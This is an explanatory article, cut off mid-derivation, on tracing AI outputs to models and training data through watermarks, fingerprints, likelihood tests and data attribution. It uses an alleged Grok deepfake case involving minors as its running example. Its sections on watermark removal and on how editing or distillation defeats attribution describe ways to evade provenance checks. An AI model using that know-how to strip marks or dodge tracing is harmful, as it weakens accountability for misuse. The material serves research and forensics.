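# Tracing AI outputs to the model and the training data behind them

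## What tracing an output means, and what accountability asks of it

Tracing an AI output means working backwards from a text, image, video or piece of code to whatever produced it. Model attribution identifies the model, model family or developer behind the output. Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to it. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey of the field, Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025) say the problem has become pressing because readers struggle to tell a model's text from a person's and because large models are too opaque for people to see why they fail. They hope that tracing will show developers what to repair, regulators where to act and data owners when to seek payment.

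Holding someone responsible takes more than naming a model, as a lawsuit in California shows. In December 2025 a teenage girl in Tennessee received an anonymous Instagram message about sexual images of her on Discord, a chat platform. She recognised them as altered versions of her own ordinary photographs. Later that month police arrested a person she knew and searched his phone. In March 2026 she and two other girls sued xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. Their *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026) alleges that an app on the phone relied on Grok to make the images. These are allegations, not court findings.

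### Five questions about one image

One question is whether AI made the image at all. The girl could see nothing false in the pictures, but she knew they were fabricated because she remembered the original photographs and had never been in the situations depicted. That settles whether the images are genuine, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for them.

Police told one girl's mother that the images were made with xAI's tool. The Washington Post's *Teens allege Musk’s Grok chatbot made sexual images of them as minors* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, outside experts identified the images as AI-made and specifically as Grok's, but it gives neither the experts' method nor its error rate. In July 2026, the plaintiffs added a second developer. In their amended complaint, quoted in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual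 abuse material* (2026), they allege that the app on the same phone relied on tools from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both statements may be true, since one app can send requests to several models, but then the app's name does not show which model made a given picture. The March complaint also dates the earliest images from 28 July 2025, when xAI released its generator Grok Imagine, and that starting date holds only if Grok was the tool.

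Tracing an output includes identifying the service and account used to make it. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that the perpetrator used neither the Grok chatbot nor the social network X, so he reached the model through another company's app. The plaintiffs allege that this company bought access to Grok and that every request ran on xAI's servers. They allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot yet document. If they are right, both companies may hold logs of the same request.

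Identifying the person depends on an older kind of evidence: a seized phone, the files on it, and messages in which the suspect traded them. An account name alone would not be enough, because people share accounts and open them under false names.

Lawyers have made at least three kinds of claim about what in the training data made an image possible. The first concerns what a dataset contained. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* connects the claim against Stability AI with a 2023 Stanford study, which found child abuse images in the web-crawled dataset behind Stable Diffusion. The second concerns particular items in the data. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reported that an abuse survivor sued xAI in August 2026, alleging that the company had trained Grok on images of her abuse. The third and boldest concerns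 what the model would have produced without some of its training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, the plaintiff in a separate case argues that Grok could not have generated non-consensual sexual deepfakes if xAI had filtered sexual and abusive content out of its data.

Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. A dataset may contain an image that made no difference to the output in dispute. In the Tennessee case, the girls' faces came from photographs that the perpetrator supplied, so the training data could explain the model's ability to depict a naked body but need not explain the likeness. For this reason, Pang and colleagues put material that reaches a model through the user's input or a document search in a separate category. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines data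 attribution as measuring the influence of each "training entity" on a model's behaviour. The entity may be a word, a single example, a group of examples or a whole domain. The question "which data?" has no definite answer until someone specifies both the entity and the behaviour.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Party to whom the answer points |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI make it? | A detector, the original photograph, a witness | Nobody yet |
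| Which model? | Comparison with candidate models, a watermark, server logs | The developer |
| Which service and account? | The app on a device, access and payment logs | The deployer, who offers the model to users |
| Which person? | A seized device, an internet address, messages | The user |
| Which training data? | An inventory of the training set, retraining, estimates of influence | The developer who chose the data, the supplier who gathered it |

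Not every link matters in every case. The federal definition of child pornography, as the March complaint quotes it, covers pictures of an identifiable minor that someone has "created, adapted, or modified" by any means. A prosecutor of the man with the phone therefore has little need to know which model he used, but a claim against xAI or Stability AI depends on that information.

### Three sources of evidence

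To identify the model that produced an output, an investigator can look for natural traces, deliberately added marks, or records. Natural traces are unintended regularities in a model's outputs, such as unusually frequent use of certain words or a faint pattern in the pixels. An investigator can use them without the developer's cooperation, but has to infer the source statistically, so every answer carries an error rate.

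Deliberate marks have to be in place before the disputed output exists. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a provider adds to outputs as the model generates them, and that a detector can find with the right key. A developer can also implant a mark in the model itself. In *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) distinguish text watermarks, which trace content, from model fingerprints, which identify a model or its descendants. They count as fingerprints both the natural features of a trained model, which they call intrinsic, and implanted ones, which they call invasive. A method that works well for a newspaper that wants to know where an article came from may therefore be useless to a company that suspects a rival of copying its model, and vice versa.

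The last source is the provenance record, which is either signed metadata attached to a file or a log on the provider's servers. The *Class Action Complaint* notes that developers' systems often save or log what their models generate. A log can give the account, the time and the prompt, none of which an analyst could recover from the natural traces in an image. Such a record is the best of the three sources of evidence when it exists and the provider hands it over.

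The company that holds the records needed to trace an output may also have the most to lose from disclosing them. A plaintiff who joined the Tennessee suit in July alleges that her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images of her with Grok. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, xAI reported the matter to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, but sent only the original photograph, without the generated images or the user's internet address. The firm says investigators then asked repeatedly for the address and got no answer. It also says the center found that police could not use 90% of xAI's reports because they lacked information about the user. xAI may not be the only company at fault. Michigan Public notes that the center had complained that many companies' reports contained too little information, though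 the law did not require them to send more.

Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. The company therefore generally sees no user queries and has no log to hand over, though the operator of an app may have one. A person who runs the model on a private computer can also delete any code that adds a watermark. Investigators then have to rely on natural traces in the output and whatever is on the device.

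### Access, and the list of suspects

How much an investigator can learn depends on access. Black-box access means only sending a model queries and studying its replies, while white-box access also allows inspecting its weights. Xu and colleagues describe fingerprints for both. White-box fingerprints come from the weights or the model's internal activity, and black-box fingerprints come from its answers to a fixed set of questions or to inputs designed to provoke a distinctive reply. Police who hold a suspect's phone have black-box access at best, through an app whose operator can change the model overnight. A court-appointed expert might get the weights. Often investigators have only a file and don't know where to send a query.

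The list of candidates matters as much as the access. In a closed-set problem the investigator knows that the true source is among the candidates. Pang and colleagues write the task of naming a model in a form that fits this case:

$$\text{source} = \underset{i}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(y \mid M_i)$$

Here *y* is the output and *M<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th candidate model; the notation omits the prompt and other conditions for simplicity. The procedure computes the probability of the output under each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest probability. It always picks one, so if the real source is not on the list, it picks a model that did not produce the output.

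In an open-set problem, the source may be none of the candidates, so the method needs a threshold below which it rejects them all. Most real investigations are open-set because people use private models, altered copies and newly released versions. If an examiner in March had compared the Tennessee images only with Grok and with Google's and OpenAI's generators, the comparison could not have identified Stable Diffusion, however accurate it was.

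Detecting AI content is an even narrower task. A detector classifies items as AI-made or human-made, without identifying which generator made them. A positive result can support the claim that a photograph is fabricated or that a student did not write an essay, but not a complaint against a particular developer.

### Missed matches and false matches

A method that tests whether a given model produced an item can miss a true match, or it can name a model that did not produce the item. Two of the properties that Xu and colleagues ask of a fingerprint, effectiveness and robustness, guard against misses. They require that an investigator be able to extract the fingerprint, even after someone has retrained or pruned the model. A third property, reliability, guards against false matches by requiring that unrelated models not show similar signatures. For accountability, a false match is usually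 the worse error because it blames the wrong party, and it is also easy to underestimate.

Suppose an investigator runs a test with a hit rate of 98% and a false-match rate of 1% on 10,000 texts, of which the suspected model wrote 2%, or 200. The test flags 196 of those 200. It also flags 1% of the other 9,800, or 98. Of the 294 matches, 196 are correct, so a match has only about a two-thirds chance of being right.

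The same calculation in odds shows that lowering the false-match rate matters far more here than raising the hit rate. Before the test, the odds that the suspected model wrote a given text are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A match multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-match rate, here 98, which gives 98 to 49, or 2 to 1. Raising the hit rate to 100% would barely help, increasing the share of matches that are correct from 66.7% to 67.1%. To make a match 99% reliable in this pool, the test's developer would have to reduce the false-match rate to about 1 in 5,000. Even an evaluator who observed no false matches would need roughly 15,000 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 5,000.

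Other evidence changes the starting odds. If police have found an app on the suspect's phone and, on that basis, think it as likely as not that a certain model made the file, the same test raises the odds from even to 98 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. But this holds only if the 1% false-match rate is right for the remaining alternatives. A rate measured on unrelated models is a poor guide to how often the test would falsely match a sister model or a modified copy.

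Testing a text against more models raises the chance of a false match. An investigator who tests one text against 50 innocent models, with a 1% chance of error each time and independent errors, has about a 40% chance of at least one false match. All of these calculations also assume that nobody is cheating. Stripping out a watermark causes a missed match, and forging one causes a false match that the evaluator's error rate, measured on honest samples, doesn't account for.

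### Lead, action, proof

How good the evidence must be depends on its use. An investigative lead only has to help someone decide where to look next. The anonymous Instagram message was a valuable lead, although the girl had no reason to trust its sender. A match with a two-thirds chance of being right is an excellent lead if the next step is to ask a provider to preserve its logs, but a poor reason to search somebody's home.

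Evidence used to justify contractual or regulatory action has to be stronger, because a mistaken action does harm. A provider may close an account, a developer may cut off an app that resells its model, or a regulator may demand documents. A fair decision requires a false-match rate measured on material like the disputed item, and a chance for the accused party to respond. Some regulatory action doesn't require tracing individual outputs. The Washington Post reports that California's attorney general, the European Commission and Britain's communications regulator opened investigations tied to Grok's image-editing features. Such investigations can concern what a product does in general.

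Proof in court must connect a particular output to a particular defendant, by a method that the other side can examine and repeat. The two-thirds figure describes a pool of texts, so a competent opponent will ask who chose the pool and how anyone knew that the suspected model had written 2% of it. These questions apply even in civil cases, where two-thirds may look like enough because a claim, unlike a criminal charge, needs only to be more likely than not.

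By these measures, the links in the Tennessee case vary widely in strength. The link to the person looks strongest, since police found images on his phone. The public evidence for the link to the model comes from a police statement and from experts whose method is unknown, and the plaintiffs have now named two developers for the same app. Without server logs or a test that can distinguish Grok's images from Stable Diffusion's, that evidence is a good lead but well short of proof. The link to the training data is weaker still, because no one can say what filtering would have prevented without training a version of either model on filtered data or estimating how it would behave.

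## Theory: why outputs carry traces of a model, and when they cannot

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Two models with different training assign slightly different probabilities. These differences leave a natural trace that an examiner can try to use to tell their texts apart. A single token provides almost no evidence, but the evidence adds up over a long text.

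### Weighing one model against another

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each depending on the prompt and on everything already written. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) illustrates this dependence with the word "rises". Its probability might be 88% after "The sun also", because Hemingway wrote a novel called *The Sun Also Rises*, but 0.1% after "The sun is".

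To compare models A and B, an examiner computes the probability of the text under each and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\Lambda = \log\frac{P_A(y\mid x)}{P_B(y\mid x)} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_A(y_n\mid x,\,y_{<n})}{p_B(y_n\mid x,\,y_{<n})}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the text and *N* its length in tokens. A positive Λ favours A. Multiplying the prior odds that A rather than B wrote the text by *e*<sup>Λ</sup> gives the posterior odds, just as multiplying by the hit rate divided by the false-match rate did in the earlier example of 10,000 texts. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-match rate misses fewer true matches.

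If A wrote the text, each token adds on average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities at that point:

$$D(p_A\,\|\,p_B)=\sum_{v}p_A(v)\log\frac{p_A(v)}{p_B(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives the divergence over a whole text as the sum of these token-by-token divergences. If they average 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the expected log-ratio over 500 tokens is 10, which means odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of A.

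A divergence of 0.02 nats is small compared with the entropy of text, a measure of its unpredictability. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) puts that entropy at about 0.71 bits per byte, or about 2 nats per token at four bytes to a token. The divergence between the two models in the example is therefore about 1% of the text's entropy.

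The odds of 22,000 to 1 describe a typical text and are not an error rate. For two models this close, the variance of Λ is roughly twice its mean, so its standard deviation is about 4.5. About two-thirds of A's texts would then give odds between 250 to 1 and 2 million to 1, and about one in 80 would point to B. An examiner who names A only when the odds reach 22,000 to 1 will wrongly name A for at most one in 22,000 of B's texts, but will also miss about half of A's.

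Radvand and colleagues prove that both kinds of error fall exponentially as the text gets longer, provided that the models stay a minimum distance apart. They also show that for some pairs of models no test can do better. The length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, but depends far more on the divergence between them. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) analyses a test that processes text one token at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. To reach odds of 99 to 1, it needs about 230 tokens on average at a divergence of 0.02 nats, and about 2,300 at 0.002.

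### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the examiner knows both models' probabilities and the prompt, that nobody has edited the text, and that one of the two models wrote it.

Anyone can compute the probabilities of a model whose weights are public, and some companies report them for their closed models. Others, including Anthropic, return only text, so an examiner has to estimate the probabilities by drawing many samples at each position. Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples per position usually came close to the exact result, but for a text of 500 tokens that means half a million samples per candidate model. Sampling is impossible if the company has withdrawn the model. The probabilities also depend on settings such as "temperature", which makes the draws more random when it is higher.

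A prompt, such as a request to write like a pirate, may change a model's output probabilities much more than switching to a rival model would. An examiner who has only the text must average over plausible prompts, and a bad guess about those prompts can reverse the result.

Editing replaces evidence about the model with evidence about the editor. In an extreme case, changing one word can make a test rule out the true model with apparent certainty. Many services never sample the least likely tokens, so if an editor inserts one of them, the text has a probability of zero under the model that produced it.

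A missing candidate is worse, because more text then makes the wrong answer look more certain. If a third model C wrote the text, the log-ratio grows on average by *D*(C‖B) − *D*(C‖A) per token. Suppose C is a customised version of A, with a divergence of 0.01 nats per token from A and 0.03 from B. The test then gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 for A over B after 500 tokens, and nearly 500 million to 1 after 1,000.

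Radvand and colleagues also offer a test for the open-set case, where the text could come from any source other than A. It compares the text's improbability under A with the improbability expected of A's own writing at the same points, and attributes the text to A if the two figures nearly agree. But text from another source may by chance be exactly as improbable under A as A's own writing, so the guarantee against false matches covers only sources that keep a minimum gap between the two figures. One sufficient condition for that gap is that the source's divergence from A exceeds A's own entropy. On the scale above, that entropy is about a hundred times the 0.02 nats of the example, so a sister model would be very unlikely to meet this condition.

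### Residues in images

Images carry traces for a different reason. Many generators first build a picture in compressed form, then use a network called a decoder to expand it into pixels. The decoder enlarges the picture in stages (upsampling) and applies the same learned filters everywhere, which can leave faint, regular patterns. Camera forensics relies on a similar effect. Small irregularities in a camera's sensor leave the same noise in every photograph it takes, so an examiner can link a photograph to the camera. A trace only has to be stable within one source and different between sources. It doesn't have to be visible, as *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) points out.

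Researchers cut images from 25 generators into 64-by-64-pixel squares and computed the strength of each spatial frequency. Every generator had its own stable spectrum. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image contains 256 such squares, so an examiner can measure the same pattern many times in a single image. The decoder cannot be the only cause of the differences between spectra, because about ten of the 25 generators use the same one, and a small neural network still distinguished nearly all the generators.

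For text, the examiner can calculate the strength of the evidence from the models' probabilities. The methods for images learn the pattern from examples, so their error rates depend on which examples the test's developers collected. Modified models cause the same problem as model C did above. When Livne and colleagues tested their network on images from a model adapted from a known one, it tended to confidently attribute them to a known related model.

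### Planting a signal with a key

A provider need not rely on natural differences. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the program takes four steps before it writes each token:

1. It computes a number from the preceding token and a secret key.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, for example of equal size.
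3. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

A simpler version bans red tokens altogether, but then the model might be unable to write "Obama" after "Barack". If green tokens get a bonus instead, an almost certain token stays almost certain, whatever its colour.

A detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the two lists at each position and counts the green tokens. If the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary and the text has *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the test statistic is:

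$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If the lists are of equal size, someone who does not know the key will use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector finds 128, *z* is about 4, and a count that high or higher would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. In a trial by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, marked texts of this length had 159.5 green tokens on average, for a *z* of more than 8.

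For accountability, a watermark has a great advantage over natural traces because its false-match rate follows from the randomness of the key, and so does not depend on how people write or which other models exist. But repetition can make the calculated rate wrong. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a journalist who writes the name 50 times will produce 50 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

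SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google applies to text from its Gemini models, chooses each token through a tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain it with a three-round example. The program draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them at random. A function that depends on the key and the last four tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The higher score in each pair wins, and ties are broken at random. The four winners meet in a second round with a new scoring function, and the two remaining candidates meet in a third. The final winner becomes the next token. A detector with the key recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. Ordinary text averages about one half, and watermarked text averages higher.

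Suppose, for example, that "big" and "large" each have a probability of 50%, and that the key gives "big" a 1 and "large" a 0. In one round, "large" wins only if the program draws it twice, so the probability of "big" rises to 75%. A key with the scores reversed would raise "large" to 75% instead. Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its original 50%, so Dathathri and colleagues can mark text without lowering its quality on average, which the green-list bonus does not guarantee.

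### Why short and factual texts carry little

Detection relies on counting green tokens, so a short text provides less evidence. If 128 of 200 tokens are green, the share is 64%. At the same share, a 50-token text has a *z* of only about 2, which about one in 40 unmarked texts would reach.

Predictable text is just as hard to trace, since a watermark can work only where the model might have written something else. In one round of the tournament, the winner's expected score is one half plus a quarter of the probability that the two candidates differ. If two words are equally likely, that is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the candidates differ only about 2% of the time, and the expected score is 0.505. A detector would need more than 600 times as much text of the second kind to gather the same evidence. Extra rounds help less and less because, as *Tracing Provenance and Detecting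 Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) explains, each round uses up some of the remaining uncertainty. Once a round has turned a 50–50 choice into 75–25, two new candidates differ 37.5% of the time instead of 50%.

*Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (Every, 2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called", after which the next token almost has to begin "Principia". Code also contains many forced choices, and nearly every token is forced in a passage that a model has memorised. Natural traces fail in the same places, because two competent models will both give the right answer a probability near 1, so the divergence between them will be near zero. In Radvand and colleagues' experiments, detectors usually needed 50 to 100 tokens of encyclopedia-like text to reach full performance, compared with 20 to 30 for news and stories.

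Better models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human preferences can make a model's answers less varied.

### From a mark to a name

If two providers watermark their outputs with different keys, a match with one key points to the provider that holds it. A provider can also give each of its models or users a separate key. In a simple variant of the green-list scheme, described in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), the key is just the green list, so each user could have a different list.

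Extra keys, like extra candidate models, raise the chance of a false match. With a threshold of *z* = 4 and a million user keys, an unmarked text would match about 30 users by chance. To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, the provider would have to raise the threshold to about 5.6, which requires about twice as much text. The provider could instead use one key to write an identification number into the text. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tests marks that carry 16, 32 or 64 bits, and 32 bits can number more than four billion accounts. In its version of SynthID-Text, detection worked best with about 100 tournament rounds, whereas Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 for a mark that carries no number.

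People without the key depend on the company that has it to confirm a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested a Claude model that Anthropic says it watermarks, but he could not conclusively confirm the watermark from outside the company.

### Whether any mark can survive a determined user

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering the output's quality, and weak if it withstands only certain specified changes. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible even against an attacker who knows neither the key nor the scheme.

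The attack assumes that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is as good as the original, and can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough and can eventually turn any good answer into any other. The attacker then only has to replace a few words, keep the change if the answer is no worse, and repeat. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the original answer or the watermark key, so the detector flags it only as often as it flags unmarked text. The provider cannot prevent this by treating every good answer as watermarked, because the detector would then also flag good answers that people wrote themselves.

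The attacker does not have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to cheat needs only another essay that would earn the same grade. The argument fails when a question has a single correct answer, because no small change leads to another good answer, but then a watermark cannot be embedded either.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the altered text came from. The models always identified the right one, so the text still carried traces of the original. Automatic judges of quality were also unreliable, and the best scored about 77% on a standard measure of agreement with human ratings. In these tests, the attack usually failed to remove the mark.

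The test of origins is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker can remove a text's watermark while its origin is still recognizable. An altered story, for example, may keep its plot long after it has lost its surplus of green tokens. The unreliable judges are a more serious obstacle for the attacker, but perhaps a temporary one, since Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

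A weak watermark can still be useful if removing it takes more effort than most people will make. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak marks can make cheating and misinformation harder. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that even an attacker who knows the lists must change roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove the strict version of their mark. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) shows that once an attacker has effectively randomised more than half of the encoded bits, no mark can both survive and avoid false matches. The effort needed to avoid a mark is also limited, because anyone with an equally good unmarked model would use that instead. For this reason, *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) considers only attackers whose own models are worse than the provider's.

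### When models come to resemble each other

Natural traces depend on differences between models, and those differences may be shrinking. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave many models the same open-ended requests and found that answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this similarity was compared only with that of answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same prompt score as similar even when they express different ideas. Some convergence remained after Schaeffer and colleagues accounted for this. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the responses compared it to a river, so that image would hardly help an examiner identify which model wrote the line.

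Models can still be distinguishable when their answers are similar. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. These scores compare meaning, whereas the likelihood-ratio test uses the probability of every token, so it can also reflect differences in how two models build a sentence when both call time a river.

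Distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), directly reduces the differences between them. Training lowers the student's average surprise at the teacher's text, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the student's divergence from the teacher. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so it can lower the surprise only by reducing the divergence. A perfect student would have zero divergence, and no test could tell its text from the teacher's. Real students do not reach zero, but if distillation cut the divergence from 0.02 to 0.002 nats per token, an examiner would need 5,000 tokens instead of 500 to reach the same expected odds.

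The same process leaves evidence of which model taught the student. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) poses the problem of identifying a student's teacher from a list of candidates. An obvious strategy is to choose the teacher that assigns the highest probability to the student's text. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, found that a teacher's typical sentence structures appear in the student during distillation and persist through later rounds of training. This helps a company that suspects a rival of copying its model. But if someone uses the student to write a fraudulent letter, and the examiner's list includes the teacher but not the student, the same sentence structures will point to a developer whose model did not write it.

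## Theory: what it means for training data to cause an output

Distillation leaves traces because training data shapes what a model writes. Showing that one document shaped one output is harder, partly because people may mean three things when they say that an output "came from" a document. They may mean that the output resembles the document or that the document supports what the output says, neither of which is a claim about cause. Or they may make the causal claim that the output would have differed if the document had been missing from the training data.

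### Resemblance, support and cause

Anyone can test whether an output resembles a document by comparing the two, without knowing anything about the model. But an output may match a newspaper article word for word because both quote the same speech, and the model may have been trained on another copy of the speech.

Support concerns whether a statement is true. If a chatbot says Canberra is the capital of Australia, any good atlas supports the answer, including one printed after the model was trained. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of link corroborative and the causal kind contributive, and criticizes researchers' loose use of "attribution" for both. So when a chatbot searches for a supporting page and cites it, the citation does not show where the answer came from.

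Training data can cause an output without resembling it. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a network that distinguished pictures of dogs from pictures of fish. For one picture of a fish, some of the training images that most helped the network classify it correctly were pictures of dogs, which a search for similar images would have missed.

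### Measuring an effect by retraining

Let *D* be a training set of *n* documents, and let *f*(*S*) be the behaviour in dispute when a developer trains the model on a subset *S* of them. For example, *f*(*S*) might be the probability that the model answers a certain prompt with a certain sentence. The leave-one-out effect of document *i* is the change caused by including it when everything else is present:

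$$\text{LOO}_i = f(D) - f(D\setminus\{i\})$$

This is the causal claim in its plainest form, and an investigator can measure it by training the model again without the document.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Imagine adding the documents one at a time in random order, training a new model after each addition, and noting how much *f* rises when document *i* arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

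$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

This formula is appealing because it is fair. Deng and colleagues explain that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: a document that never changes *f* gets a value of zero, two documents with identical effects get the same value, values for separate behaviours add up, and the values of all the documents sum to the total effect. Ghorbani and Zou stress that a document's value depends on the learning algorithm, the behaviour measured and the other data.

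An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset, or more than a billion models for 30 documents. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orderings of the documents and stop adding documents from each one when more data barely changes performance. Even with better sampling, the number of training runs generally grows at least in proportion to the number of documents. The method is more practical for dividing credit among ten publishers, who form only 1,024 subsets, than among a billion web pages.

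A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts *f*(*S*) from the list of documents in *S*. Researchers train many models on random subsets, such as random halves of *D*, record the behaviour of each model, and fit a linear regression:

$$f(S)\approx \beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i$$

The coefficient β<sub>i</sub> is the score of document *i*. Once researchers have fitted the formula, they can add up coefficients to predict what would happen if any given group of documents were removed. This assumes that the documents' effects add up, but in one common case they don't.

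### Two copies of one document

Suppose that documents A and B are identical and that either is enough to make the model reproduce a certain sentence. Then *f* is 1 if the training set contains A, B or both, and 0 if it contains neither.

If the developer removes A, the model still learns the sentence from B, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 1 − 1 = 0. The effect of B is also 0. The Shapley value averages each document's contribution over the two possible orders of adding them. In either order, the first document raises *f* from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each document gets one half. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that in larger groups of redundant examples, every member also has a leave-one-out effect of zero, while the Shapley value splits the group's contribution equally.

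A's coefficient in the datamodel depends on how the researchers draw their subsets. Adding A makes a difference only when B is absent, so if each document enters a subset independently with probability *t*, A's coefficient is 1 − *t*. That is 0.5 if the subsets contain half the data and 0.1 if they contain 90% of it. Deng and colleagues describe a family that includes all these measures. Leave-one-out corresponds to *t* = 1, and the Shapley value averages over every *t* from 0 to 1. The measures give A different values because they differ in how much of the other data is present when A is added or removed.

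A leave-one-out effect of zero is a poor defence against blame. If two suppliers sold a developer the same illegal images, each could truthfully say that the model would have been no different without its copy, but removing both copies would show an effect of 1. The developer could have removed both, so the effect of the pair is the relevant figure for the developer's responsibility, regardless of how one judges each supplier.

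*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) points out that if royalties are based on leave-one-out scores, two owners of the same data might both earn nothing, even if the data was crucial. It proposes Shapley values instead, which average a document's contribution over all the orders in which the documents could be added. But Shapley values reward copying. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that if someone duplicates an entire dataset, the original documents lose half their total value to the copies. Counting only the orders in which the original comes before its copy could avoid this, but someone would have to establish which document is the original.

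A Shapley value of one half is a document's share under a rule of division, and that rule needs a separate justification. The value does not mean that the output would have been half as likely without the document. Without A, the output would have been exactly as likely as before. The shares also depend on which participants are included. The ordinary version assigns the whole effect to the documents, whereas *Who's responsible?* (2019) extends the Shapley value so that the designer of the learning algorithm also receives a share.

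### From retraining to a formula

Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical. Koh and Liang adapted the influence function, an older statistical tool, to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining.

Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a training example *z*, the loss *L*(*z*, θ) measures how badly a model with those parameters fits the example. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss:

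$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Now give one example *z* a little extra weight ε. The best parameters become:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon}=\underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\{R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\}$$

If ε is 0, this is the original model. If ε is −1/*n*, the extra term cancels the example's term in the average, which is the same as deleting the example. To estimate the effect of deletion, we calculate the rate at which θ̂<sub>ε</sub> changes with ε at 0, then extrapolate linearly to −1/*n*.

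At a minimum the slope is zero, so, writing ∇ for the vector of slopes with respect to the parameters (the gradient):

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Let Δ = θ̂<sub>ε</sub> − θ̂ be the movement of the parameters, and let *H* be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R* at θ̂, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For a small movement, a first-order expansion around θ̂ gives:

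$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\big[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta\approx 0$$

The first term is zero because θ̂ minimises *R*. The product of ε and Δ is negligible because both are small. What remains is Δ ≈ −ε*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), and dividing by ε gives the influence function:

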